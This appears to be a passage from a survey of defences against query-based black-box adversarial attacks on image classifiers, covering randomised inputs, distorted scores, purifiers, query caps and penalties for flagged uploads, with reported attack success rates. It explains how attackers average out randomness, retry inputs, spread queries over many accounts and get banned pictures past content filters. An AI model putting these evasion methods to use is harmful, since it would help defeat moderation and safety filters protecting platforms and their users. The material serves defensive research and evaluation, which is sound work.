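Some defences are so weakly randomised that an attacker doesn't need repeats. *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* (Gao, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) studies defences that alter each input at random before it reaches the model. One of them rotates each image by a random angle of up to 90 degrees either way. On 1,000 ImageNet images, a white-box attack on this defence succeeded every time, whether it used 50 steps with one gradient per step or ten steps with five gradients averaged per step.

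Gao and colleagues then attacked five published defences that earlier researchers had broken by averaging 10 to 1,000 gradients per step. They used one gradient per step, adjusted the size and number of steps, and still succeeded 96.1% to 100% of the time. None of their attacks needed more gradient computations than the original, and one needed 200 instead of 30,000. They explain that an attack with many small steps already averages over the randomness, because errors in successive steps partly cancel.

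More randomness would make averaging harder, but it also makes the model less accurate. A provider can recover the accuracy by training the model on randomly altered inputs, so that it gives the same answer whatever the alteration. Gao and colleagues prove, in a simple setting, that this training removes some of the robustness that the randomness provided.

Their setting has two classes of numbers, normally distributed around $-1$ and $+1$ with variance 1. The classifier predicts the class from the number's sign. The defence adds random noise with mean 1 and variance $\sigma^2$ before classifying, and the attacker can move the number by up to $\epsilon$. The table lists the values their formulas give for $\sigma = 1$ and $\epsilon = 0.5$.

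| Classifier | Accuracy without attack | Share of right answers that survive attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84.1% | 82.2% | 69.1% |
| Noise added, classifier unchanged | 71.1% | 85.7% | 60.9% |
| Noise added, classifier adjusted to it | 76.0% | 83.9% | 63.8% |
| Majority vote over many noisy copies | 84.1% | 82.2% | 69.1% |

Gao and colleagues measure robustness by the third column, where the noise seems to help. The last column shows that noise also lowers accuracy under attack, because the classifier gets more inputs wrong before anyone attacks. These figures are for an attacker who can find the best change without queries, so they leave out the extra queries a black-box attacker needs because of the noise. A provider who averages over many draws to give customers steady answers also removes the need for those extra queries.

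### Trying the same input again

A random defence also gives an attacker more than one chance. If an altered image fools a fresh draw with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $r$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^r .$$

An image that works 5% of the time has a 64% chance of working at least once in 20 attempts. The attacker needs only the label and can resubmit the same image each time.

In *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) call this the nag factor, after children who keep asking until their parents give in. They measured it on randomised smoothing, a defence that classifies many noisy copies of an image and returns the majority vote. They classified 100,000 noisy copies of each CIFAR-10 test image and grouped the results into votes of different sizes. For comparison, they built a fixed version that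 uses the same noise patterns for every query.

Both versions had the same expected accuracy on the first attempt. With more attempts, the random version became less accurate, while the fixed version's accuracy stayed the same. This happened at every vote size, including the 100-copy vote used in the original defence. The results of larger votes vary less, so an attacker needs more attempts to get a mistake.

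They also ran white-box attacks on three randomised defences and on versions of them with fixed noise. Randomised smoothing was equally robust with fresh or fixed noise once it used about five copies. Fixing the noise had almost no effect on a defence that cleans images with an energy-based model. The third defence, DiffPure, adds noise to an image and removes it with a diffusion model. It kept 88% accuracy with fresh noise, 83% when it alternated between two noise patterns and 67% when the noise was fixed.

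Lucas and colleagues conclude that most of DiffPure's robustness comes from the cleaning. But 21 points depended on changing the noise, and it is unclear whether a better attack would have removed them. They recommend avoiding randomness where possible. Their advice is about defences against white-box attackers, and they accept that randomness makes query attacks harder. A provider that fixed one random choice for all inputs would stop repeated attempts but give black-box attackers a fixed model to search.

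How much the extra attempts matter depends on what the attacker wants. Someone trying to get one banned picture past an upload filter needs a single success, while someone who wears patterned glasses to fool a face-recognition gate every morning needs them to work nearly every time. Nguyen and colleagues use the stricter standard, counting an attack as successful only if the model's average output gives the wrong label. By this standard, a defence can look safe for a face-recognition gate but still be unsafe for an upload filter.

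The provider of a filter can check each upload several times and block it if any check raises an alarm, so that a picture must pass every check to get through. With three independent checks, a picture that passes each one 5% of the time gets through only once in 8,000 attempts, but one that passes each 90% of the time still gets through 73% of the time. Three checks also need three times the computation and block more harmless pictures. A harmless picture that raises an alarm in 1% of checks would be blocked in about 3% of attempts.

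### Giving each input a fixed answer

The provider can prevent exact repeats from revealing anything new. One way is to store each answer and return it whenever the same input comes back. Another is to choose the members with a secret function of the input:

$$\text{members}(x)=H(\text{key},x).$$

Here $H$ is a cryptographic function whose output looks random to anyone without the key. Each image always gets the same ensemble members, chosen by what looks like a separate random draw. Unlike a single random choice fixed for all inputs, this method leaves noise in the difference between the outputs for two images. It also needs no record of past queries and gives customers consistent answers.

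Both methods stop attackers who resend exactly the same input, but not those who change it slightly. If one pixel value changes by 1/255, the server treats the image as new and makes a new random draw, while the margin barely moves. The attacker can therefore average over 40 nearly identical images, and the multiplier stays at about 40. Small changes like this also let an attacker retry an image until a draw gives the result they want.

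Keyed draws can even help an attacker who needs a repeatable result. An image that works on only 5% of fresh draws stays unreliable, but with keyed draws the attacker can expect to find a version that works after trying about 20 slight variations. That version then keeps working until the provider changes the key or the models.

Rounding the image before computing the key makes similar images share a draw, but it works poorly when an image contains many numbers. Suppose the server rounds each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image to a multiple of 0.1. Raising one number by 1/255 changes its rounded value about 4% of the time, so a typical image has about 120 numbers for which this change produces a new draw, three times as many as the attacker needs for 40 repeats.

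The provider could compute the key from something coarser, such as the average brightness of a few large areas, so that small changes rarely affect it. But then the same members answer for all images that share a key, so the differences between those images' outputs contain no noise. The attacker can compare the images as if the service used a single fixed model. If no change within the size limit alters the key, the Square Attack needs roughly its usual number of queries.

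Returning one stored answer for the whole group avoids this, because the attacker learns nothing until a change is large enough to leave the group. The drawback is for customers whose images are similar but not the same, such as two scans of a patient taken a month apart. If the decision boundary runs through a group, some of its images get the wrong label. Larger groups force the attacker to take larger steps, but they also cause more of these errors.

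## Adding noise to inputs, features or scores

A provider with only one model can still give an attacker varying or misleading answers by adding random noise to each input or to the numbers inside the network, or by changing the scores just before returning them. These methods take about as much computation as running one model, while random subset serving requires running several. But they leave the provider with one model's weaknesses. An attacker who averages out small input noise faces nearly the original model, whereas one who averages out an ensemble's randomness still faces the average of several models, which is usually a little more robust than a single model.

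### Noise on the input

The simplest method adds fresh Gaussian noise to every image before it reaches the model. The server returns $F(x+\nu v)$, where $v$ is random and $\nu$ is the standard deviation of the noise on each pixel value. Byun and colleagues proposed this in 2021 as small noise defence, with $\nu$ at 0.001 or 0.01. In the same year, Qin, Fan and colleagues proposed slightly larger noise in *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* and worked out what the protection depends on.

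Their central result is that protection depends on the ratio of the defender's noise to the attacker's step. To see why, suppose that the margin is roughly linear near the image, with gradient $\nabla L$. A random step of size $\mu$ typically changes the margin by $\mu\|\nabla L\|$. The noise typically changes each answer by $\nu\|\nabla L\|$, and the difference between two answers by $\sqrt2\,\nu\|\nabla L\|$. The gradient cancels out of the ratio, and the chance that the attacker misreads the direction of a random step is

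$$\frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\!\Big(\sqrt2\,\frac{\nu}{\mu}\Big).$$

The attacker misreads about 5% of steps if the noise is a tenth the size of the step, 30% if the two are equal, and 48% if the noise is ten times the size of the step.

Qin and colleagues proved bounds that depend on the same ratio, both for attacks that estimate gradients and for local search. But as *Dashed Line Defense* points out, these are upper bounds on how much the noise can hinder an attack, and a provider needs a guaranteed minimum.

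Larger steps help the attacker, up to a point. The natural evolution strategies attack almost never failed against a CIFAR-10 model when the noise and the step were both 0.01. But on ImageNet, raising the step from 0.01 to 0.05 increased its failure rate from 5.1% to 22.8%. The defender therefore wants noise larger than the largest step at which the attack still works.

More noise also makes the model less accurate, because it pushes ordinary images across the decision boundary. Byun and colleagues found that a ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet fell from 76.1% to 75.5% with noise of 0.01 and to 73.9% with noise of 0.02. Small noise can still disrupt an attack because attackers send images that are very close to the boundary. On CIFAR-10, noise of 0.01 changed the predicted label for about 2% of ordinary test images, compared with about 25% of the images sent by four decision-based attacks.

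Qin and colleagues reduced the loss of accuracy by training the model further on noisy images, which let them raise the noise to 0.05. The table shows how often the Square Attack failed within 10,000 queries at an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 0.05. The attacker knew about the noise and tuned the size of the squares and the number of repeats per query.

| Defence | CIFAR-10, clean accuracy | CIFAR-10, attack fails | ImageNet, clean accuracy | ImageNet, attack fails |
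|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.6% | 2.0% | 74.9% | 0.0% |
| Noise of 0.02 | 93.6% | 11.6% | 73.0% | 10.1% |
| Noise of 0.05, with training on noisy images | 92.4% | 37.8% | 71.2% | 14.6% |
| Adversarial training | 89.5% | 49.9% | 61.6% | 15.9% |
| Adversarial training and noise of 0.05 | 87.4% | 73.0% | 58.2% | 38.6% |

Noise alone did little against this attacker. It helped most when combined with adversarial training, adding about 23 percentage points on both datasets. It also worked better against weaker attacks. The Bandit attack, which reuses earlier gradient estimates to save queries, failed on about half of the images when the noise was 0.02.

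The same defence looks much stronger in other tests. With noise of 0.02 and the same limit on ImageNet, the Square Attack failed on about 25% of images in *Random Logit Scaling*, which used the standard version of the attack and 10,000 queries. It failed on 53% in *Dashed Line Defense*, which allowed 2,500 queries against a different network. The range from 10% to 53% probably comes more from the attacker's tuning and number of queries than from the noise.

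Byun and colleagues reported even stronger results, but they did not test the Square Attack. On 250 ImageNet images with 20,000 queries each, noise of 0.01 cut the average success rate of six other attacks from 87.9% to 10.0%. They argue that averaging cannot fully cancel the effect of the noise, because a network's average output on noisy images differs from its output on the clean image. For the function $x^\top x$, noise of 0.01 on an ImageNet-sized image shifts the average by about 15.

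The argument is weaker than it looks. In that example, the shift is the same for every image, so it cancels when the attacker compares two images. The attacker also wants to fool the noisy model, because that is the model being served, so the noisy model's average output is the right thing to measure.

Input noise also did little against an attack that used gradients from substitute models to guide its queries. Combining the noise with adversarial training reduced the attack's success rate from 100% to 42.4%.

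### Noise inside the network

Nguyen and colleagues add the noise to the output of a hidden layer, which they call randomised feature defence. Let $h(x)$ be that output. Their analysis uses the same linear approximation and adds one factor to the formula for input noise:

$$\frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\!\Big(\sqrt2\,\frac{\nu}{\mu}\cdot\frac{\|\nabla_h L\|}{\|\nabla_x L\|}\Big).$$

The new factor compares the margin's sensitivity to the hidden features with its sensitivity to the pixels. It tends to grow as an attack pushes an image towards the boundary, so the noise becomes more disruptive.

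Adding noise at the most sensitive layer also changes the labels of more of the ordinary images, so sensitivity alone isn't enough to choose a layer. Noise can change an image's label when it is large compared with $L/\|\nabla_h L\|$, the image's margin divided by its sensitivity. If the provider accepts a 1% loss of accuracy, the 1% of images with the lowest ratios determine how much noise it can add. The best layer is one where the images with high sensitivity also have large margins. By this measure, the deeper layers of VGG19, an older image network, were better places to add noise than the input.

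Feature noise had a large measured advantage over input noise on one network and a small one on most others. On CIFAR-10, with each kind of noise set to lower VGG19's clean accuracy by about two points, accuracy after 10,000 Square Attack queries was 27.1% with input noise and 58.4% with feature noise. On ImageNet, with the same drop in clean accuracy, the choice of network mattered far more than where the noise was added. Accuracy was 17.8% with input noise and 22.2% with feature noise for VGG19, 39.8% and 41.5% for a ResNet-50, and 66.0% and 69.0% for DeiT, a vision transformer.

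Attackers can choose larger steps here too. When Square Attack was run against VGG19 on CIFAR-10, tripling the initial square size from the least effective setting lowered accuracy from 47.4% to 27.0% with input noise and from 65.8% to 54.9% with feature noise.

### Random transformations and purifiers

A server can also alter the whole image at random. One early method resizes each image by a random amount and pads it to a fixed size. In the tests by Byun and colleagues, this method cut the average success rate of the six attacks on ImageNet from 87.9% to 22.5%. It also lowered clean accuracy by about two points and required some extra computation, because the padded image is larger.

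A purifier is a small network that tries to remove adversarial changes before the classifier sees the image. *PuriDefense* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2024) found that a single fixed purifier hardly helps against an attacker who sends queries. On CIFAR-10, accuracy after 2,500 Square Attack queries was 0.9% without a defence and 2.1% with a fixed purifier. Like the secret keys, a fixed purifier acts as another part of the model. Smoothing every image in a fixed way even made the attack faster.

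Their remedy imitates an ensemble. They train several purifiers with different designs, all on adversarial examples made with white-box attacks. The server cuts each incoming image into patches and sends each patch to a randomly chosen purifier. Because each patch passes through only one purifier, the defence needs about as much computation as a single purifier, however many are in the pool. Cutting the image into more patches probably makes the answers less noisy, as larger subsets do in an ensemble.

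This defence kept accuracy at 67.8% after 2,500 Square Attack queries with an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 8/255. Clean accuracy fell from 94.8% to 84.1%, although Guo and colleagues describe it as comparable to the undefended model's. An adversarially trained model did about as well, with 67.3% under attack and 85.5% on clean images. Combining the two methods raised accuracy under attack to 78.7%, with 84.6% on clean images. None of the five attacks Guo and colleagues used repeats queries to average out the choice of purifiers.

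### Scores that mislead a search

All of these defences can change the label, so they cause some errors for customers. A provider can avoid this by changing only the scores. Boundary defence, a method from 2022, adds noise to the raw scores, but this can still change the label when two classes have similar scores. Later methods keep the label fixed and try to send the attacker's search in the wrong direction.

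Chen, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Attack on Attackers*, make progress look like failure. They divide the margin, measured in raw scores, into intervals of length $\tau$. In the linear version of the defence, a true margin $L$ in an interval with midpoint $c$ appears as

$$L_{\text{shown}} = 2c - L .$$

With $\tau = 6$, the first interval runs from 0 to 6 and has its midpoint at 3. A true margin of 5 appears as 1, and a true margin of 4 appears as 2. An attacker who lowers the true margin from 5 to 4 therefore sees the displayed margin rise from 1 to 2 and rejects the change. The server then adjusts the raw scores in 100 small steps so that they show the false margin while the confidence stays close to a well-calibrated value. This adds about 15% to the time per image.

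This works very well against an ordinary attacker. On CIFAR-10, with perturbations limited to 8/255 and 2,500 Square Attack queries, accuracy was 0.1% without a defence, 49.2% with input noise, 67.4% with adversarial training and 80.6% with the linear version. Clean accuracy did not fall, and the confidence scores became slightly more reliable. A fixed ensemble of three smaller networks, trained so that attacks would transfer poorly between them, kept only 23.9% accuracy.

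An attacker who suspects the reversal can allow for it. Chen and colleagues found that an adapted attack lowered the linear version's accuracy from 81.4% to 57.3% within 100 queries. They therefore proposed a sine version, in which the displayed margin rises and falls in smooth waves. It kept 76.4% accuracy in the same test, but 100 queries was too few to show how well it holds up against a longer attack. With 2,500 queries on ImageNet, an adapted attack in *Dashed Line Defense* lowered one network's accuracy from 61.7% to 41.5% with the sine version and from 79.9% to 17.5% with the linear one. The sine version was also the fixed defence that *Random Logit Scaling* broke on CIFAR-10, as described earlier.

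Smooth curves have stretches where the displayed margin moves steadily in one direction, which an adapted attack can follow. The method in *Dashed Line Defense* breaks up these stretches. For an interval that starts at $b$, let $r = L - b$. The server shows one of two values:

$$\text{high: } b + h\tau + (1-h)\,r, \qquad \text{low: } b + h\tau - h\,r .$$

Each interval consists of thin slices that alternate between the high and low values. With the settings used in the tests, $\tau = 6$ and $h = 0.3$, a true margin of 5.0 appears as 0.3, while 4.9 appears as about 5.2 and 4.0 as 0.6. Once an attacker reaches 5.0, every smaller positive margin looks worse, so the search makes no further progress unless a single change takes the margin below zero.

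For a version that picks high or low at random, the three researchers behind it proved that a standard search succeeds with probability at most

$$p^{\lfloor(\tau-\epsilon)/\epsilon\rfloor},$$

even with unlimited queries. Here $p$ is the chance of the high value and $\epsilon$ is the most that one step can change the margin. With $p = 0.5$ and $\epsilon = 0.5$, this is one in 2,048. Yet the standard Square Attack succeeded on 9% to 28% of ImageNet images, depending on the network. The bound assumes that the image starts with a margin of at least $\tau$ and that every step is small, but the Square Attack's opening stripes are one very large step.

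They also tried three adapted attacks. The most effective one sometimes accepted changes that seemed to make things worse for the attacker, and it left the three defended networks with 60.9%, 66.3% and 81.4% accuracy. The same attack left the undefended networks with 58.1%, 61.5% and 78.0%, so it was too weak to reveal much about the defence or establish a worst case.

None of the attacks used knowledge of $\tau$ and $h$ either. The distortion gives every positive margin a different reading, so an attacker who knew these settings could recover the margin. The protection therefore depends on keeping $\tau$ and $h$ secret.

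*Random Logit Scaling* brings randomness back. For each query, the server draws a new factor for all the raw scores:

$$z' = m\,z, \qquad m \sim \mathrm{Uniform}(a,b).$$

A large factor pushes the top class's probability towards 1, and a small one makes the probabilities more even. On ImageNet, with a ResNet-50, 10,000 queries and a limit of 0.05, factors from 0.5 to 10 lowered the Square Attack's success rate from 100% to 59.6%. Extending the range to 1,000 lowered it to 48.5%. The earlier CIFAR-10 results show that repeating queries undoes much of this protection.

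The successful attacks against the wider range took 14 queries on average. Most of them probably succeeded with the initial stripes or soon after. No defence that preserves the model's predicted label can prevent this, because the attacker only has to see that label change.

The confidence scores also become less reliable. On CIFAR-10, the average gap between confidence and accuracy rose from 2.7% to 4.0% with the narrower range and to 4.5% with the wider one. This larger gap matters to a hospital that sends low-confidence scans to a doctor, but not to a service that only displays the label.

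The defence of Javeri and colleagues (October 2026), called gradient confusion, uses the provider's knowledge of its own model. For each image, the server computes the direction that would really lower the margin. It then searches for altered scores whose apparent slope points as far from that direction as possible:

$$\min_{\tilde y}\ \big\langle \nabla_x f,\ \nabla_x \tilde f\,\big\rangle \quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\hat y-\tilde y\|_1 \le \xi .$$

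Here $f$ is the true margin, $\tilde f$ is the margin the attacker sees, $\hat y$ and $\tilde y$ are the true and altered probabilities, and $\xi$ limits the total change. The server solves an approximation of the exact problem because the slope depends on the scores it is still choosing. On ImageNet, it adjusts only 20 of the 1,000 probabilities to save time. If the altered scores would change the label, the server restores the original label.

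If the apparent slope is off by an angle $\theta$, an attacker misreads about $\theta/\pi$ of small random steps. Over ten CIFAR-10 images, the angle averaged 25 to 28 degrees with gradient confusion and 8 to 10 degrees with the sine version of the 2022 defence. Even with gradient confusion, the attacker misreads only about 15% of steps. A search could normally recover from this, but the distortion is fixed, so the same errors recur on every query and the search can settle on an image that only looks like an improvement.

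Javeri and colleagues compared five defences on CIFAR-10 against Square Attack with 1,000 queries, and gradient confusion gave the lowest success rate. Its lead nearly disappears when the attacker adapts. When gradient confusion protected a vision transformer on ImageNet, the standard attack succeeded on 33.8% of images, and neither of two adapted attacks did better. The stronger adapted attack succeeded on 36.2% against random scaling and 40.5% against the sine version. With 1,000 images, this gap between gradient confusion and random scaling could be chance. Both adapted attacks were designed for other kinds of defence, so one designed for gradient confusion might do better.

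This method also changes the scores most. The absolute changes to an image's probabilities totalled 0.58 on average, compared with 0.33 for random scaling and 0.11 for input noise. The 0.58 average exceeds the intended limit of 0.5, perhaps because the server rescales the probabilities afterwards.

### Attackers who see only labels

Defences that change only the scores give no protection against decision-based attacks. Nguyen and colleagues confirmed this on CIFAR-10 with a label-only attack called SignFlip. Under attack, a ResNet-50 kept 20.5% accuracy without a defence, 20.4% with the 2022 score-altering defence, 82.5% with feature noise and 85.5% with input noise. The noise lowered clean accuracy by four to six points. RayS, another label-only attack, was more effective than the score-based attacks in their tests, even against defended models, so a provider can't assume that attackers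 need the scores.

Random purifiers also help. Guo and colleagues measured 82.9% accuracy under the Boundary Attack with a random purifier, compared with 60.0% without a defence. On ImageNet, Byun and colleagues found that input noise of 0.01 cut the success rate of HopSkipJump, a faster boundary-following attack, from 99.6% to 8.4%. An attacker can regain some of that success by repeating each query and taking the most common label. On CIFAR-10, with 200,000 queries per image, 20 repeats raised HopSkipJump's success rate from 31.0% to 46.6%.

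Random subset serving blurs the decision boundary in the same way, and it defended better than input noise against the Square Attack in Vo's tests. A provider with a single model could combine input noise with altered scores to defend against both kinds of attacker, or withhold the scores.

### Results under matching conditions

The table gives Square Attack success rates at an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 0.05. Only figures in the same column are comparable. The CIFAR-10 column comes from Javeri and colleagues (ResNet-18), the next from *Random Logit Scaling* (ResNet-50), and the last two from *Dashed Line Defense* (WideResNet-50). The last column shows the most successful of four versions of the attack. None of the four repeats queries, so the column overstates how well input noise works.

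| Defence | CIFAR-10, 1,000 queries | ImageNet, 10,000 queries | ImageNet, 2,500 queries | ImageNet, 2,500 queries, strongest version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 100% | 98.4% | 98.4% |
| Input noise, 0.01 | 80.5% | 85.9% | 53.6% | 53.6% |
| Input noise, 0.02 | – | 75.5% | 46.7% | 46.9% |
| Feature noise | – | 77.5% | – | – |
| Noise on raw scores | 64.1% | 87.8% | – | – |
| Reversed scores, linear | – | – | 26.6% | 77.8% |
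| Reversed scores, sine | 43.4% | – | 47.6% | 63.2% |
| Random scaling, 0.5 to 10 | 47.3% | 59.6% | – | – |
| Dashed-line scores | – | – | 27.7% | 39.1% |
| Gradient confusion | 30.7% | – | – | – |

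## Limiting the number of queries and the detail of answers

Noise and random subsets protect a model mainly by making the attacker send more queries. Whether that stops an attacker depends on how difficult or expensive it is to send them, which the provider controls through prices, usage caps and rules for opening an account. The provider can also return less detail in each answer, or require the sender to do some computation before getting one. Most of these limits affect honest customers too.

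### What an attack costs in money and time

Suppose that an attack needs $N$ queries. The provider charges $p$ for each query and lets each account send $R$ a day, and the attacker opens $A$ accounts at a cost of $a$ each. The attack costs $C$ and takes $T$ days:

$$C = Np + Aa, \qquad T = \frac{N}{A R}.$$

For example, an attack that needs 10,000 queries at \$0.0015 each costs \$15. If the provider caps each account at 100 queries a day, the attack takes 100 account-days, which could mean one account for 100 days or 100 accounts for one day. If the provider also randomises its answers and the attacker has to repeat each query 40 times, as in the earlier example with five members drawn from ten, the fees rise to \$600 and the time to 4,000 account-days.

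The price in this example is realistic. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) reports that 121 queries about an image cost \$0.15 for GPT-5 and \$0.21 for Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, or between 0.13 and 0.18 cents per query. Small models can be far cheaper. *FlipJev* (2026) attacks a commercial model that answers set questions about a text. Its searches on e-mails used 47,183 queries in total and cost \$2.48. At that rate, the 400,000 queries of the longer attack would cost \$21.

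How much the cap adds depends on the cost of an account. The next table continues the illustration for an attacker who wants to finish within 30 days, which takes four accounts for the shorter attack and 134 for the longer one. The last row is for an attacker who can get only one account.

| Cost of an account | 10,000 queries | 400,000 queries |
|---|---|---|
| Free | \$15 | \$600 |
| \$1 | \$19 | \$734 |
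| \$50 | \$215 | \$7,300 |
| Only one available | 100 days | 11 years |

The cap achieves almost nothing if accounts are free, because the attacker can open 4,000 of them and finish in a day for the same \$600. It makes the longer attack hopeless only if each person is limited to one account. A provider can make accounts harder to open by asking for a phone number, a payment card or an identity document. Honest customers then lose some time and privacy, and those who can't or won't supply the document lose access. The checks do little against an attacker who buys accounts that other people have opened, unless the provider can detect that one attacker controls many accounts.

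Raising the price per query is a poor defence, because most of the extra cost falls on customers. A business that sends a million queries a month at \$0.0015 each pays \$1,500, so doubling the price costs it another \$1,500 every month. An attacker who needs 10,000 queries pays an extra \$15 once. Randomised answers are better targeted, because they multiply the number of queries an attacker needs without changing the number a customer needs.

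Caps per minute mostly protect the servers. A limit of 60 queries a minute still allows 86,400 a day, and the Square Attack's average of 134 queries against an undefended network would take a little over two minutes. To hinder an attacker, a cap has to cover a day or longer and allow fewer queries than the attack needs, while still allowing enough for honest customers. Such a cap is easy to set for an app whose users check a few photographs a day, but much harder for a service whose customers include hospitals or online shops. If the provider lifts the cap for large customers, an attacker has a reason to pose as one.

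A very low query cap stops many attacks. In *Breaking High Confidence* (2026), two earlier score-based attacks on face recognition succeeded only about 0.5% and 1.2% of the time when limited to 100 queries, though the paper's new attack did better. Zheng and colleagues found that images far from the decision boundary need more queries for any query-based attack, so lowering the cap protects those images first.

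Newer attacks make it harder to set a useful cap on queries. Liu and colleagues designed their label-only attack for budgets below 100 queries. It chooses its first direction from the statistics of the image, without querying the model. On a ResNet-50, the boundary in that direction was 0.078 away on average in $\ell_\infty$ distance, compared with 0.32 to 0.52 for the starting directions of earlier attacks. The usual limit on the perturbation is 0.05, so the attack makes much of its progress before its first query.

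### Penalties for flagged queries

A provider that filters banned content can count something more telling than queries. An attacker who wants to get a banned picture past a filter will, along the way, upload many versions that the filter catches, and each of these can count against the account. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, therefore price the two kinds of query separately:

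$$\text{cost} = Q_{\text{total}}\,c_0 + Q_{\text{flagged}}\,c_{\text{flagged}} .$$

Here $c_0$ is the basic cost of any query and $c_{\text{flagged}}$ is the extra cost of one that the filter flags as bad.

Debenedetti and colleagues estimated from the published rules of social media platforms in 2023 that a flagged query costs an attacker roughly 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as an ordinary one, assuming that new accounts are the main expense. Meta stopped an account from posting for a day after seven violations and for 30 days after ten, but allowed albums of 1,000 photographs. Twitter allowed 2,400 posts a day and suspended accounts for repeated violations.

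They then counted flagged queries for existing label-only attacks on a ResNet-50, treating each ImageNet photograph's correct label as the one the filter would flag. At least half of every attack's queries were flagged. They also adapted several attacks to approach the boundary mostly from the unflagged side, which takes more queries but triggers fewer flags. The table gives the number of queries needed to reduce the median change to the image to 10 in $\ell_2$ norm, or to 8/255 in $\ell_\infty$ norm. The figures for the adapted attacks are calculated from the ratios they report.

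| Attack | Norm | Total | Flagged | Total, adapted | Flagged, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | $\ell_2$ | 9,731 | 4,975 | about 1.7 million | 686 |
| Boundary Attack | $\ell_2$ | 4,555 | 3,843 | – | – |
| Sign-OPT | $\ell_2$ | 2,873 | 1,528 | about 520,000 | about 840 |
| HopSkipJump | $\ell_2$ | 1,752 | 953 | about 1.1 million | about 610 |
| HopSkipJump | $\ell_\infty$ | 3,591 | 1,789 | – | – |
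| RayS | $\ell_\infty$ | 328 | 244 | about 390 | about 103 |

Counting flagged queries does not change the ranking of the attacks until attackers adapt them. The adapted version of OPT, the least efficient of the four $\ell_2$ attacks, triggers fewer flags than any of the original versions, and only the adapted HopSkipJump triggers even fewer.

For $\ell_2$ attacks, the adaptation may not be worth it. The adapted HopSkipJump avoids about 340 flagged queries but sends about 1.1 million more unflagged ones, so it is cheaper only if a flagged query costs at least 3,300 times as much as an ordinary one, a ratio in the middle of the estimated range. *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) similarly objects that attacks designed only to avoid flags can send millions of unflagged queries, which also cost something, for every hundred flagged ones. With a cap of 100 queries a day per account, 1.1 million queries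 would take 11,000 account-days, so a daily cap and a penalty for flagged queries work well together.

RayS is a more serious problem, because its adapted version needs few queries of either kind. Debenedetti and colleagues tried it on a commercial detector of sexual images, using 200 pictures. The original attack needed 225 queries, of which 172 were flagged, and the adapted one needed 311, of which 79 were flagged. At seven violations per account, the original attack needs about 25 accounts and the adapted one about 12. The changes to the pictures were visible, at 32/255, partly because the service accepted only ordinary image files. That restriction doesn't harm honest users, but it forced the attack to take coarser steps than in the laboratory, because a pixel value in such files can't change by less than 1/255.

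Every query to the detector in this test cost the same, and flagged queries carried no penalty, since customers are supposed to send it suspicious pictures. If a platform filters uploads with a detector that anyone can buy access to, an attacker could presumably refine a picture by querying the detector directly, then upload only the finished version to the platform.

Penalties should especially hinder score-based attacks, because these usually start from the banned picture and their queries are flagged until they succeed. If the filter returned scores, the Square Attack's 134 queries would use up about 19 accounts at seven violations each. If the answers were also randomised and the attacker repeated each query 40 times, the attack would use up roughly 770. Few attackers would want to manage that many accounts, and according to *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024), even a few hundred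 flagged queries are enough to alert a defender.

Penalties can fall on honest users because filters make mistakes. If a filter wrongly flags 1% of harmless pictures, someone who uploads 1,000 holiday photographs collects about ten violations. A strict rule therefore needs an accurate filter, or staff to check the flags before anyone loses an account. Penalties also make sense only where an answer can itself be a sign of misuse. A service that labels birds has no reason to penalise a customer for sending hundreds of pictures of a sparrow.

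### Google Cloud Vision

The number of queries an attack needs can also fall quickly, leaving an old cap too high. In 2017, Ilyas and colleagues attacked Google Cloud Vision, a commercial service that labels images. They altered a photograph of two skiers, within an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 0.1, until the service labelled it "dog". *Partial Information Attacks on Real-world AI* (labsix, 2017), the team's announcement, explains that the service returned a varying number of likely classes with scores that were hard to interpret. The attack got around this by starting from a photograph of a dog and gradually turning it into the skiers while keeping "dog" among the answers.

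Juuti, Atli and Asokan (2019), in *Making targeted black-box evasion attacks effective and efficient*, estimated that an earlier attack on Google's image service took about 20,000 queries, which would have cost \$26 at 2019 prices. Their own attack achieved the same result with about 500 queries, for about \$0.60. If each account were limited to 100 queries a day, the earlier attack would take one account 200 days, and theirs would take five. They computed the changes to the image using publicly available networks and queried Google's service only to check the results.

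These figures come from a single pair of images and a service that kept changing. By March 2019 Google had retrained its model, and the altered photograph from 2017 no longer fooled it. In January 2019 Juuti and colleagues needed about 400 queries at a limit of 0.05, but by May they needed about 500 at the looser limit of 0.1. Retraining evidently helped, but not nearly enough to offset the improvement in the attack.

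Their laboratory tests show more clearly which attackers a cap stops. They attacked four ImageNet networks that returned only the top class and its score, using at most 1,000 queries per image. The attack that estimated gradients purely from queries never succeeded. Their two new attacks, which used public networks as guides, reached the chosen wrong label on 69% to 96% of images, with a median of 8 to 14 queries. An earlier method that also relied on public networks succeeded on 26% to 84%, with a median of one or two queries. The public networks had been trained on the same images as the targets, which favoured the attacker. Google had trained its model on private data with different labels, which probably explains why attacking it took hundreds of queries instead of about ten.

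### Scores, top classes and labels

*SoK* (2023), a review of how researchers evaluate black-box attacks, sorts services by whether they return every score, the scores of the top few classes, or only a label. Most real services return the top few scores. Google's service has tens of thousands of labels, so returning a score for each would use more bandwidth, and ordinary customers lose almost nothing from a shorter list.

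It also does little against untargeted attacks, because the margin they follow depends only on the two highest scores. It hinders targeted attacks more, because the class the attacker wants usually starts far down the list. The next table shows how the targeted attack of Ilyas and colleagues performed against Inception-v3 as it received less information. The cost column uses the 2018 price of Clarifai, another commercial image service, which was \$2.40 per thousand queries.

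| What the service returns | Success rate | Median queries | Cost | Account-days at 100 a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All scores | 99.2% | 11,550 | \$28 | 116 |
| Top label and its score | 93.6% | 49,624 | \$119 | 496 |
| Top label only | 90% | 2.7 million | \$6,480 | 27,000 |

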